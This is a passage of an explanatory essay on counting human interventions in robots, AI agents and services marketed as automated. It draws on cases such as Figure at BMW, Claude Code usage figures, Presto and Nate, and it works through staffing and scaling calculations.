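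Comparing interventions with product quality can also mislead. In a distillation column, returning more condensed liquid to the top (the reflux) makes the product purer. But *Data Quality Over Quantity* describes plant data in which high reflux went with low purity, because the controller and the operators both raised the reflux when purity fell. For the same reason, product quality may be worst on the shifts with the most interventions, even if every intervention helped.

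Interventions may occur on a different shift from the one where the problem started. Desborough and Miller describe a typical case in which a night operator retunes a controller to maximize output. The day operator, who doesn't know about the change and is trying to save energy, gets repeated alarms, switches the controller to manual and adjusts it by hand for the rest of the shift. All the interventions occur on the day shift, so an analyst would find the cause only by checking the previous night's configuration changes.

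### A humanoid robot with a target of zero

Robot makers publish much less data than a plant's data historian contains. One of the best-known recent deployments was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02, a humanoid robot made by the US company Figure, picked up sheet-metal parts and placed three at a time on a fixture for welding. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the project lasted 11 months, and the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts.

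Figure's three main measures were cycle time, placement accuracy and interventions, which it defined as the number of times a person must pause or reset the robot. Its goal was zero interventions per shift. Figure deserves credit for choosing and defining this measure, but it published only the goal and not the actual number, although it writes that "every intervention logged" influenced the design of the next robot.

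Everything else Figure disclosed is consistent with very different intervention rates. At ten hours per shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, and 90,000 parts is 30,000 loads of three, or 240 per shift. One intervention per shift would mean one every 240 loads. Ten per shift would mean one every 24 loads, or an average of one an hour, and would require someone to be on call. The number of shifts is also uncertain, because Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took part. If they ran at the same time and the 1,250 hours is their combined total, each worked about 62 shifts.

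Output was also lower than the required cycle time of 84 seconds per load would allow. The robot averaged one load every 150 seconds (30,000 loads in 1,250 hours). The extra 66 seconds may have come from waiting for other machines, slow cycles, or stops while someone reset the robot. A record of stops and their causes would help distinguish between these explanations.

The definition of an intervention leaves out some human help. If a worker straightens a part on the fixture without pausing or resetting the robot, the count stays at zero. The accuracy target was more than 99% of loads per shift, which would still allow about two bad loads in 240. A shift could therefore meet both targets and still need someone beside the fixture.

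BMW's next project won't provide a direct comparison because both the robot and the task will be new, and a lower intervention rate could come from either. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* quotes a BMW manager on the plan to use the newer Figure 03 to put parts in order in logistics.

Research papers often disclose more, as those on the forest robot and Tommoro's simulated arm do. But in both cases, as at BMW, the people who built the system also measured it.

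### Remote help for warehouse robots

Warehouse robots that pick items from bins can get help from remote staff. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) names Amazon, Nimble and Plus One among the companies whose robots hand over control to such staff when they are at risk or can't make progress, but it doesn't give the number of staff or how often this happens.

A small difference in how often robots need help has a large effect on staffing. Suppose a robot picks 600 items an hour and each remote rescue takes 20 seconds. If it needs help with 1% of items, it runs for ten minutes between rescues, and by the fan-out formula, one person can handle at most 31 robots. At 3%, it runs for 200 seconds between rescues, and the limit is 11. The less reliable robots need almost three times as many helpers, even though a vendor could describe the two kinds as 99% and 97% autonomous.

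### How long a laboratory runs alone

Chemists have proposed a measure that separates the machine's performance with and without help. In a *self-driving laboratory*, robotic equipment runs experiments and software chooses the next one from the results. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, recommend reporting how long such a laboratory can operate in four forms:

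| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | How long it actually ran without help | How long it actually ran with help |
| Theoretical | How long it could run without help | How long it could run with help |

One example is a reactor that makes materials in tiny droplets. One of its ingredients degraded within two days, so someone had to prepare a fresh batch every two days. Apart from that, the reactor could run for a month without stopping or cleaning. Its demonstrated lifetime was therefore two days unassisted and up to a month assisted.

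A month of operation takes about 15 batches, so someone has to return 14 times. If the laboratory moved to a building where nobody works at weekends, a batch made at 5 p.m. on Friday would run out at 5 p.m. on Sunday, and the reactor would be idle until staff arrived at 8 a.m. on Monday. That would waste 15 hours a week, or 9% of the time, and nobody could have predicted the loss from the one-month figure alone.

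A scheduled refill is not an intervention under the rules used for the factory log, because it is a way of loading material. A system can therefore have an intervention rate of zero and still need people, and its unassisted lifetime shows this need. The label "closed-loop" can also hide the need, because it describes how a laboratory runs its experiments and not how soon someone has to come back. Volk and Abolhasani use the label for systems that carry out, analyse and choose experiments without any human involvement, and they list the work with the droplet reactor as an example.

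They also recommend reporting the average demonstrated lifetime across trials. This is sensible because the longest run may have been lucky. A laboratory whose five runs lasted 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 days has a record of 18 days and an average of six, but four of those runs lasted four days or less.

### Corrections that retrain the robot

In some fleets, an intervention can also reduce the need for later ones. Hoque and colleagues describe robots that all run the same control program, called a *policy*, which chooses actions based on what a robot's sensors detect. When a robot is uncertain or at risk, a person takes over remotely. The system stores each situation with the action the person chose, retrains the policy to imitate those actions, and sends the new version to every robot. One person's correction can therefore help the whole fleet, but a careless correction will also spread to every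 robot.

Only steering produces this training data. When someone puts back a cube that a robot has dropped, which the researchers call a *hard reset*, the robot can continue but learns nothing from it. Similarly, clearing the factory cell's thirty jams by hand would improve its program only if engineers used the event records to change it.

Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods for deciding which robots get help first. The researchers judge them by *return on human effort*, which in simplified form is

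return on human effort = (*M* / *N*) × completed tasks / (1 + human time),

where *M* is the number of human supervisors and *N* the number of robots. Human time covers only the periods when someone is actually helping a robot, and the experiments measure it in units of 100 time steps. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. If 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 6,000 tasks using 300 units of help, the return is 0.1 × 6,000 / 301, or about 2.

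This measure works well for comparing methods with the same numbers of people and robots, as the researchers did. It would mislead a manager who used it to decide how many people to hire. If 20 supervisors instead of 10 gave the same 300 units of help and output stayed the same, the return would double to 4, although the company would be paying twice as many people. A better measure for staffing is completed tasks divided by all paid hours, including time spent waiting.

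Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and 10 supervisors in three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking and a robotic hand turning a cube. Their best method sends supervisors first to robots that are stuck, then to those that are most uncertain, then to those most likely to get stuck. It achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the methods they compared it with. At the start, however, it leaves stuck robots idle so that supervisors can produce training data. Measuring output only in that period would underestimate the fleet, while measuring it only later would miss some of the idle time and supervision needed to train the robots.

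In the hand task, the best method unexpectedly needed more hard resets than some of the others, perhaps because a robot can drop the cube again after a reset but not while it sits idle. The quiet night shift had few interventions for the same reason.

The factor of 8.8 is weak evidence about human supervisors, because the supervisors in the simulation were computer programs that switched between robots instantly and understood each situation perfectly. The researchers also tested four real robot arms that pushed blocks, with two people helping. Their method still performed best, but only by a small margin. One reason they suggest is that people may choose any of several equally good pushes. The robot then becomes uncertain which to copy and asks for help it doesn't need.

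### Output that includes the corrections

Return on human effort counts a completed task whether or not a person steered the robot through part of it. This works for judging people and robots together, but a reader can easily mistake their combined output for the robot's own. The next table covers two months of work by a hypothetical picking robot, which a remote supervisor corrects when she notices a problem. For now, we assume that every correction was necessary.

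| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Picks attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Completed without help | 900 | 920 |
| Completed after a correction | 80 | 40 |
| Failed | 20 | 40 |
| Success with help | 98% | 96% |
| Success without help | 90% | 92% |
| Corrections per 1,000 picks | 80 | 40 |

In January the robot managed only 90% of picks alone, but a vendor could advertise 98% by including the picks that the supervisor corrected. In February the picks that needed help fell from 100 to 80, while corrections fell from 80 to 40 because the supervisor caught half of the problems instead of four-fifths. She may have been tired, or looking after more robots. The vendor could still announce that the robot needs half as much human help. Hoque and colleagues prefer robots that ask for help, because people get tired and can't watch many robots effectively.

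As with Waymo's cars, however, an engineer can reduce the number of requests without improving the robot, by raising the uncertainty threshold that triggers them. Easier items would also reduce the number of corrections. A falling intervention rate is therefore good evidence of a better robot only if the tasks, threshold and supervision have stayed the same and failures have not risen.

The 92% is the share of picks the robot completed without help while help was available. Its success rate without a supervisor could be higher, because it might have completed some of the 40 corrected picks by itself, or lower, because a correction that untangles two items may also make the next pick easier. To measure that rate, a company would have to test the robot with nobody available to help.

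If engineers retrain a robot's policy every night, the month's average intervention rate combines about 30 versions and may not describe any of them. Engineers should keep one version unchanged while they measure it, and separately report the corrections used for training, since those took people's time too.

A short, useful report of the February result could read: "One robot attempted 1,000 picks using one version of the software. It completed 920 without help and 40 after remote corrections, and failed 40. One person supervised eight robots, and corrections to this one took 25 minutes." The report should also define a correction and state who did the counting. Figure could publish a similar report on its work at BMW, giving the number of shifts each robot worked, the number of pauses and resets, the number of parts workers straightened by hand, and the minutes these interventions took.

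## Software agents and services sold as automated

In software, human help can be harder to notice than a worker freeing a jammed part. It may be one line typed into a chat window, and the person who typed it may not think of it as help. Suppose a company asks an *AI agent* (a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions) to merge two customer lists while an employee supervises. She notices that it is keeping old addresses and corrects the instruction. Later the agent gets stuck in a loop, so she stops and restarts it. She also rewrites its summary before sending it to her manager. Three days later, a colleague in billing finds 40 customers who appear twice and deletes the duplicates without telling anyone.

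All four actions are interventions, but the agent's log contains only the first two. The original summary and the edited one may be stored in different programs, and the billing system records the deletions as the colleague's ordinary work. The colleague repairs the agent's work without reporting it, like the inspector who refits parts the robotic cell has already logged as finished. Some follow-up messages aren't rescues, though, because the agent wasn't failing. The employee may change the task halfway through because she decides she wants only the customers in France.

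### Toil

Google's *site reliability* teams, which keep large online services running, had a way to measure some of this work long before AI agents became common. In the company's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Vivek Rau defines *toil* as work tied to running a service that tends to be manual, repetitive, automatable, reactive and without lasting value, and that grows in proportion to the service. Toil includes restarting stuck servers by hand, but not redesigning them so that they stop getting stuck.

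The growth criterion is the most useful one for a company that wants to expand. If 100 servers need five restarts a day and each restart takes six minutes, one person spends half an hour a day on restarts. At the same rate, 1,000 servers would take five hours a day.

Google aimed to keep toil below half of each engineer's time, leaving the rest for work that reduces toil. Rau reported that toil averaged about 33% of engineers' time in quarterly surveys, although some engineers reported none and others 80%. He also calculated a minimum from the duty roster. In a team of six, each engineer spends one week in six as the first responder and another as backup, so at least a third of the time is open to interruption.

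Toil and interventions overlap only partly. Creating user accounts by hand is toil, but it doesn't correct an automated system. Working out why an agent misread a contract is an intervention, but Rau would probably not call it toil, because it takes judgement. This limits how far Google's remedy applies to AI agents. An engineer can write a script to restart servers, but the corrections an agent needs may grow with the number of tasks and still be too varied to script.

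### Approvals, interruptions and answers

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for writing software. By default, Claude Code waits for the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt at any time. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%.

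More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A *turn* lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

Whether experienced users help more or less therefore depends on what the analyst counts. Over 100 turns of five actions each, a beginner who approves every action and interrupts 5% of turns would intervene 505 times. An expert who has every action approved automatically and interrupts 9% would intervene nine times. Counting only interruptions would make the expert appear to help almost twice as much as the beginner.

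A log should list approvals separately from corrections. The 500 approvals meet the definition of a rescue because the agent would have stopped without them, but the stops would have come from a setting that the user can quickly change.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, but the company also notes that these users may be attempting harder tasks. Selection may matter too, because people who found the agent unreliable are unlikely to have used it heavily. The figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

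The reasons for interrupting give a rough idea of how many interruptions were rescues. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19% were clearly not rescues, because the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. The remaining third were for other reasons. Claude, the model behind the agent, classified the reasons.

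A count of interruptions also leaves out the answers people give when the agent asks a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. If users answered most of these questions, counting only interruptions would miss more than half of the interventions on such tasks, even before including approvals.

The post gives only one figure for interventions themselves. Between August and December 2025, the average among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic made the agent, employed the users and had Claude judge which sessions succeeded. The company does not say in the post whether an approval or an answer counts as an intervention.

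A session is also a poor measure of exposure. If sessions had become 40% shorter, interventions per hour would hardly have changed. Hours of use would be a better measure, and Anthropic seems able to estimate them, since it later estimated average use at 20 hours a week in an analysis of about 400,000 sessions.

For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic could examine only single actions, such as one edit to a file. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These percentages could be too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. They could also be too low, because Anthropic cannot see what its customers do with the results, such as having an employee routinely repair an agent's output.

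### Success with help and success without it

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same post reports that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range involved at least one intervention. This is consistent with the announcement because the definition includes human direction, so "automated" here does not mean "unsupervised".

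The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The company measured its own agents and did not define what counted as an intervention.

"Over half" is the share of successful tasks that involved a human intervention, so a task with one typed correction counts the same as a task with forty. It leaves out the time people spent on tasks that failed anyway. The tasks that involved an intervention did not necessarily need it, although OpenAI concludes that its agents "still require significant human steering" to succeed.

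As with the picking robot, a company should report success with and without help separately. Here is an invented set of 100 agent tasks:

| | Nobody helped | Somebody helped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Failed | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | **45** | **55** | **100** |

The agent completes 40% of the tasks alone and 85% when its supervisor can help. Just over half of the successes (45 of 85, or 53%) involved help, as in OpenAI's figure.

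A vendor could also advertise an 89% success rate on tasks where nobody intervened, since 40 of those 45 succeeded. This is the most misleading of the four figures because people step in when a task is going badly, so the tasks they leave alone are mostly the easy ones.

If nobody had been available to help, the agent would have completed between 40 and 95 of the tasks, depending on how many of the 55 it could have done alone. To narrow this range, an engineer can restore the original files and rerun the 55 tasks with nobody answering. If 20 succeed, the unassisted rate is about 60%. The engineer should also rerun the other 45, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If colleagues had to fix six of the 40 unassisted results after delivery, the agent completed only 34 tasks without help in the original run.

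An agent with this record could still be well worth having. If each task takes a person six hours, doing all 100 by hand takes 600 hours. If the supervisor spends half an hour on each of the 55 tasks that need help and then does the 15 failed ones herself, she works about 118 hours. The company saves about 80% of the labour, provided it keeps the supervisor. If it removes her because of the agent's 85% success rate, it may receive dozens of bad results with nobody to notice them.

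### When output grows faster than review

Anthropic and OpenAI measured their own products, whereas *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study by outside researchers of a software company with several hundred engineers. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the main version.

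The average active developer's output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

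The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. Two other findings suggest that this happened because reviewers had run out of time, not because AI-written code needs fewer corrections. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. AI-labelled pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after the researchers adjusted for size.

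The percentages also understate the growth in code that no human reviewed, because the number of pull requests rose too. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later had 310. At each period's rate, about 11 of the 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, a ninefold increase.

There is no sign that this did immediate damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though not against hidden defects or code that becomes harder to maintain. Many of the earlier reviews may not have prevented any problems.

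The study counts reviews rather than interventions. A reviewer's comment may change nothing, and the review data omit the time a developer spends correcting an agent's code before submitting it. The company also welcomed AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so He and colleagues regard the gain in output as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company judged its success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not show the change in who was checking the code.

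### Order takers abroad and purchases by hand

Developers who use a coding agent know that they are supervising it, but people who invest in an automated service may not know that humans are involved. Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, described how the system worked in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

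From September 2022, some restaurants used a version built on Presto's own speech recognition. Software turned customers' words into text, workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order, and software read back a confirmation. A more advanced version, which Presto began to test in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

Presto told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, and claimed in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. For the rate, Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If staff step in on 50 of 1,000 orders and workers abroad enter all 1,000, the non-intervention rate is 95% by Presto's definition, but zero if the workers abroad are also counted.

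The narrower definition is useful to a restaurant owner, who pays her own staff and has good reason to ask how often they will have to step in. But an investor wants to know whether Presto could serve ten times as many restaurants at a profit, and with the original version it would have needed about ten times as many order takers. Even by the narrower definition, the claim was too high for Presto's own technology. In December 2023 the company disclosed that this technology averaged 85% across the restaurants using it and reached 95% or more at only some of them.

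Several Presto executives had seen the problem. In October 2022 one warned colleagues against quoting an "automation rate", because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected to the figures given to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". According to the SEC, Presto clarified its public statements only after it learned of the investigation. The company settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to commit no further violations but, taking its poor finances into account, imposed no fine.

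The allegations about the shopping app Nate are more serious, and no court has confirmed them. The app offered to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he told investors AI made the purchases without human intervention, except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the real automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines filled in the checkout forms by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million.

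Nate measured its automation rate on an internal dashboard. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard, told employees to keep the rate secret and sometimes called it a trade secret. Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has filed a parallel civil case. No verdict or plea appears to have been reported by October 2026, and Saniger is presumed innocent.

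### Amazon's checkout-free shops

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave, and the system uses cameras and shelf sensors to calculate the charge. In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India supported the system by reviewing video and labelling images. It also reported that there were about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in 2022, against an internal target of no more than 50.

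Amazon rejected this account and denied that anyone watched shoppers live to write their receipts. It said the staff mainly labeled video so that engineers could improve the software, and also checked a small minority of visits in which the software could not confidently determine the purchases.

The two accounts may partly describe different things. Labelling video to train the next version doesn't change any customer's receipt, so it isn't an intervention in the system's operation, though the company still has to pay for it. Deciding whether a customer took one yoghurt or two before Amazon charges her is an intervention, and it is also a rescue if the software would have charged the wrong amount. Seven hundred reviews per 1,000 sales would not necessarily mean that 70% of sales needed review, because a single difficult visit could need several.

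Settling the dispute requires numbers as well as these distinctions. Amazon did not say in its reply how large the "small minority" was, and The Information's figure came from unnamed sources. Three totals for the same month would be enough: all visits, visits that a person checked before the customer was charged, and receipts that the person changed.

### Deceiving investors and misleading oneself

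Better logging won't stop a company from deceiving investors about how much of the work people do, because the company already has a fair idea of the amount. If the prosecutors are right about Nate, the company already had the correct number on a screen that few people could open.

Investors can protect themselves by asking for a count of human interventions that includes those made by contractors, then comparing it with the payroll. If a company handles 10,000 orders a day and claims that 95% need no human help, 500 orders need some. At three minutes each, that is 25 hours of work a day, enough for three or four people, or perhaps ten with an allowance for waiting. If the company is billed for 200 contractors a month, investors would have good reason to ask why it needs so many.

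A company can also mislead itself when nobody has the correct number, or when people receive a narrowly defined number without knowing the definition. Presto's executives knew about the order takers abroad, but at its largest customer the system ran on another company's technology. Presto passed on that supplier's success rates of 95% to 99% without checking them and, according to the SEC, did not know in detail how much human work lay behind them. It also had no established process for reviewing its filings. The main provision the SEC applied requires only negligence, so the finding doesn't depend on whether anyone intended to deceive.

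### Callers who give up

Customer service has a common measure that can mislead a company with entirely honest managers. The *containment rate* is the share of calls or chats that an automated system handles without passing the customer to a person. Here are 1,000 invented calls:

| What happened | Calls | Counted as contained |
|---|---|---|
| The system solved the problem | 500 | Yes |
| The caller gave up | 150 | Yes |
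| The caller accepted a wrong answer | 50 | Yes |
| The caller hung up and emailed an employee the next day | 100 | Yes |
| The system transferred the caller to a person | 200 | No |

The containment rate is 80%, but the system solved only 50% of the problems in the 1,000 calls. If the company hides the option to speak to a person and 150 of the 200 transferred callers give up instead, containment rises to 95% and the system still solves 500 problems. The company also fails 150 people whom its staff would have helped. A vendor that charges for each contained call would earn more from the change.

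The robotic cell's night shift had few interventions, but its output also fell, which a manager would eventually notice. When a caller gives up on an automated service, the company loses no money that day, so the failure is easier to miss.

The containment rate also makes staffing estimates too low. Someone who plans from it expects staff to handle 200 contacts for every 1,000 calls, but they handle 300 because 100 callers come back by email. A different team may answer those emails, and nobody connects them with the failed calls. Matching contacts by customer over the following week would reveal these cases.

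Callers who never return are harder to classify. Someone who hangs up halfway through may have lost patience, or may have heard the opening hours and needed nothing else. The company can ask a random sample of contained callers whether the system solved their problem. In this example about 69% would say yes, including 50 people who don't yet know their answer was wrong. The true share is 62.5%, so someone also has to check a sample of the answers.

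## Deciding whether to scale

A company that has counted its interventions can use the figures to decide whether to install more machines and how many people to hire with them. The decision takes six steps:

1. Estimate what share of the interventions the log contains.
2. Divide the logged rate by that share.
3. Use the differences between existing sites to find how high the rate at the new site could plausibly be.
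4. Convert that rate into staff and waiting times, for ordinary days and for days when many machines need help at once.
5. Work out the worst that could happen if a rescue came late or never came.
6. Expand, hold at the present size, or narrow the task.

### Ten more cells

Suppose a company runs one robotic cell at each of five sites, with an operator beside it, and wants to put ten cells in a sixth factory. The ten cells would make 600 parts an hour if they never stopped. The factory needs 420, so the cells must run at least 70% of the time. The manager plans to hire one attendant for all ten, and a rescue will take her two minutes on average, including the walk. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones for the cell.

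The logs show 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.4 stops per running hour at the five sites. After comparing them with observers' notes, the company estimates that each log contains half of the stops. The corrected rates are therefore 3.0, 3.4, 3.8, 4.2 and 4.8, with an average of 3.8. The upper prediction limit for a sixth site is 6.0. The machine-interference model gives these results for one attendant and ten cells:

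| Stops per running hour | Average wait | Uptime | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (average in the logs) | 1.8 minutes | 89% | 535 |
| 3.8 (corrected average) | 4.9 minutes | 69% | 416 |
| 6.0 (upper limit for a new site) | 8.4 minutes | 49% | 294 |

With one attendant, output would fall slightly short of the factory's needs at an average site and far short at a bad one, although a manager who trusted the logs would expect far more parts than the factory needs. Two attendants with five cells each would produce 429 parts an hour at the upper limit and 497 at an average site, so the plan needs a second attendant.

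This result depends heavily on the first step. If the logs contain only 40% of the stops, the upper limit rises to 7.5 and output with two attendants is about 384 parts an hour, which is too few. Another week of observation would cost little compared with ten cells.

To handle a surge in stoppages, the company needs a rule for when to reject a pallet of parts, and a stock of finished parts to use until the replacement arrives. Adding staff would not be enough. If a supplier delivers warped parts and every cell stops after two minutes, two attendants can keep only about two of the ten cells running, and ten attendants could keep only five running. If replacing the pallet takes two hours, the factory will use 840 finished parts while the cells make about 240, so it needs 600 in stock.

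A late intervention at this cell usually only reduces output, but the consequences can be worse if nobody intervenes. At the existing sites, an inspector refits parts that the cell has fitted the wrong way round. If the sixth factory has no inspector, such parts will reach customers.

The company should expand if the new site can meet its target at the upper limit with staff it can hire, and if a late or missing rescue would not endanger anyone. It should hold if the plan works only at the average rate, or if a cheap test could settle an important doubt. Narrowing makes sense when one kind of job causes many of the stops. For example, if one awkward housing causes half of them, people could load that housing by hand and leave the rest to the robot.

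The company should not scale yet. At all five sites, an operator straightens crooked parts before they cause a stop, and an attendant with five cells will often be at another cell when a part needs straightening.

### Withdrawing help on purpose

A *withdrawal test*, in which staff deliberately withhold help, would show how many more stops to expect without those corrections. The company could choose 16 shifts at one site and randomly pick eight on which the operator works as usual. On the other eight, she stays behind a line on the floor and goes to the cell only after it has halted.

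Suppose the cell stops 240 times in the eight ordinary shifts and 311 times in the shifts without her corrections. Its average running time between stops falls from 15.7 minutes to 12, so it stops 30% more often per running hour. Allowing for chance, the true increase could be anywhere from about 10% to 55%, and the range would be wider if the stops came in clusters.

An increase of 30% raises the upper limit for the new site from 6.0 to 7.8 stops per running hour. The cells would then produce about 375 parts an hour with two attendants and just over 420 with three. The company should therefore budget for three attendants per shift instead of the one it first planned. Three may be slightly too many, because attendants will straighten some crooked parts as they walk past. At the wages and machine costs used earlier, a part could cost 69 cents instead of the 43 cents estimated from the logs.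 If the company would still buy the cells at that cost per part, it can expand.

If failing to intervene might break something, staff can start by testing the machine in simulation, where failures do no damage. They can then give it harmless tasks, such as loading scrap parts or, for a software agent, editing a copy of a customer list. They can also let the machine do its real work with a *safe stop*, which halts it before it can do damage. The stops show how often the machine runs into problems, but not whether it would have recovered on its own.

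The test should use the waiting times and settings planned for the new site. If engineers intend to let the robot make three more attempts before it signals for help, they should test that version. The comparison should cover bad parts, damage and near misses as well as output, since a robot that makes more attempts may also crush more housings.

Withholding help is unethical when someone who has not agreed to the risk could be hurt. A robotaxi company should not leave passengers at a dark junction to see how the car performs without help, and a hospital should not let a wrong dose through to find out whether the software catches it. Employees also deserve advance notice of a test and a promise that nobody will blame them for the lost output.

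Some tests are harmless but reveal little. The operator may help out of habit, or managers may choose tasks so easy that the robot needs no help. Rare events are a bigger problem because the eight shifts without preventive help contain only about 62 running hours. Even if nothing dangerous happened in them, the true rate could still be as high as one dangerous event every 21 hours, by the rule of three.

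### Rescues that prevent different things

At two minutes each and $30 an hour, a thousand resets cost $1,000 in wages. A single rescue that prevents a death matters far more, so the log should give each rescue a *consequence class*, based on what would probably have happened without it:

| Class | Without the rescue | Example | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The machine waits safely | A part jams and the cell halts | Determines staffing and waiting times |
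| Bad result | Faulty work goes out | The cell fits a part the wrong way round | The new site needs someone to check the work |
| Damage | Equipment or goods break | The gripper closes on the fixture | Adds repair costs and lost production |
| Injury | Someone could be hurt or killed | The arm starts moving while a technician is inside the fence | No expansion until the machine is safe without a timely rescue |

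The company should set a separate limit for each class, because combining the classes into one score can hide a dangerous change. Suppose a delay counts as one point and a possible injury as 100. A program with 300 delays scores 300, and a new version with 150 delays and one possible injury scores 250. The new version scores better, although somebody now has to act in time to keep a colleague from getting hurt.

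A clean record in the injury class is weak evidence too. If the five cells have run for 10,000 hours in total without such a rescue, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as three per 10,000 hours. Ten cells that run for 70% of 4,000 scheduled hours a year would run for 28,000 hours in total, so they could need about eight such rescues a year despite the clean record. The company needs another kind of evidence, such as tests showing that the arm cannot move while the gate is open.

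### Why zero interventions is a poor target

A low intervention rate is a reasonable target because every rescue takes someone's time, and some require a person to reach into a machine. In a surge, reducing requests per machine can help more than any realistic amount of hiring, as it did in the example of the 800 delivery robots. A target is also easy to understand and gives engineers a reason to remove the causes of stops. For example, halving the jams caused by worn grippers would be a sensible goal.

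A machine can reach zero interventions by never requesting help. Suppose a picking robot requests help with 80 of every 1,000 picks, 20 of which would otherwise have gone wrong. Engineers change its settings so that it requests help with only 20 picks, 12 of which would have gone wrong. The company handles 60 fewer requests but gets eight more bad picks. If each request costs 50 cents in labor, the change saves $30, so it loses money overall if a bad pick costs more than $3.75.

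More generally, if the person's answer is always right, a question is worth asking when

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking.

If a mistake costs $100 and asking a human costs 50 cents, the robot should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.5%. The best number of interventions is therefore above zero as long as the robot is sometimes uncertain and its mistakes are expensive. Kyle Vogt made a similar point about cost when he said Cruise had little to gain from reducing remote help much further.

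Nieves (2026), in *It's Time for the Robotics Industry to "Prove it"*, goes further and argues that the most reliable deployments are designed around human supervision when it is needed. He thinks people are still much better than machines at dealing with a dented carton or a misplaced label. He runs Plus One Robotics, whose robots hand difficult picks to remote staff, and he gives no figures to support the claim. But his view fits the calculation, at least for items where mistakes are costly.

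A target of zero may also lead the people who keep the log to record fewer stops, or to help in ways that the definition leaves out, as Figure's definition at BMW would have allowed. If a factory pays a bonus for a low count and the share of stops that get logged falls from 50% to 25%, the recorded rate will halve even though the machine hasn't changed. A manager who sets a target should check again after a few months how complete the log is, and also track bad results and unanswered requests.

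### Operators who seldom have to act

When a machine improves, its operators get less practice. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that skills would decay and attention would drift, and later studies partly support her. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

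*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall.

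Both studies suggest that operators need to practice diagnosing faults as well as handling the controls. If a serious fault happens once a year at a factory with 12 attendants, each will deal with one every 12 years on average. Two hours of drills a month for all 12 would take 288 hours a year and cost $8,640 at $30 an hour. The expansion budget should include that cost, and it would be a mistake to cut the drills because the intervention rate has fallen.

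### What buyers, insurers and regulators can ask for

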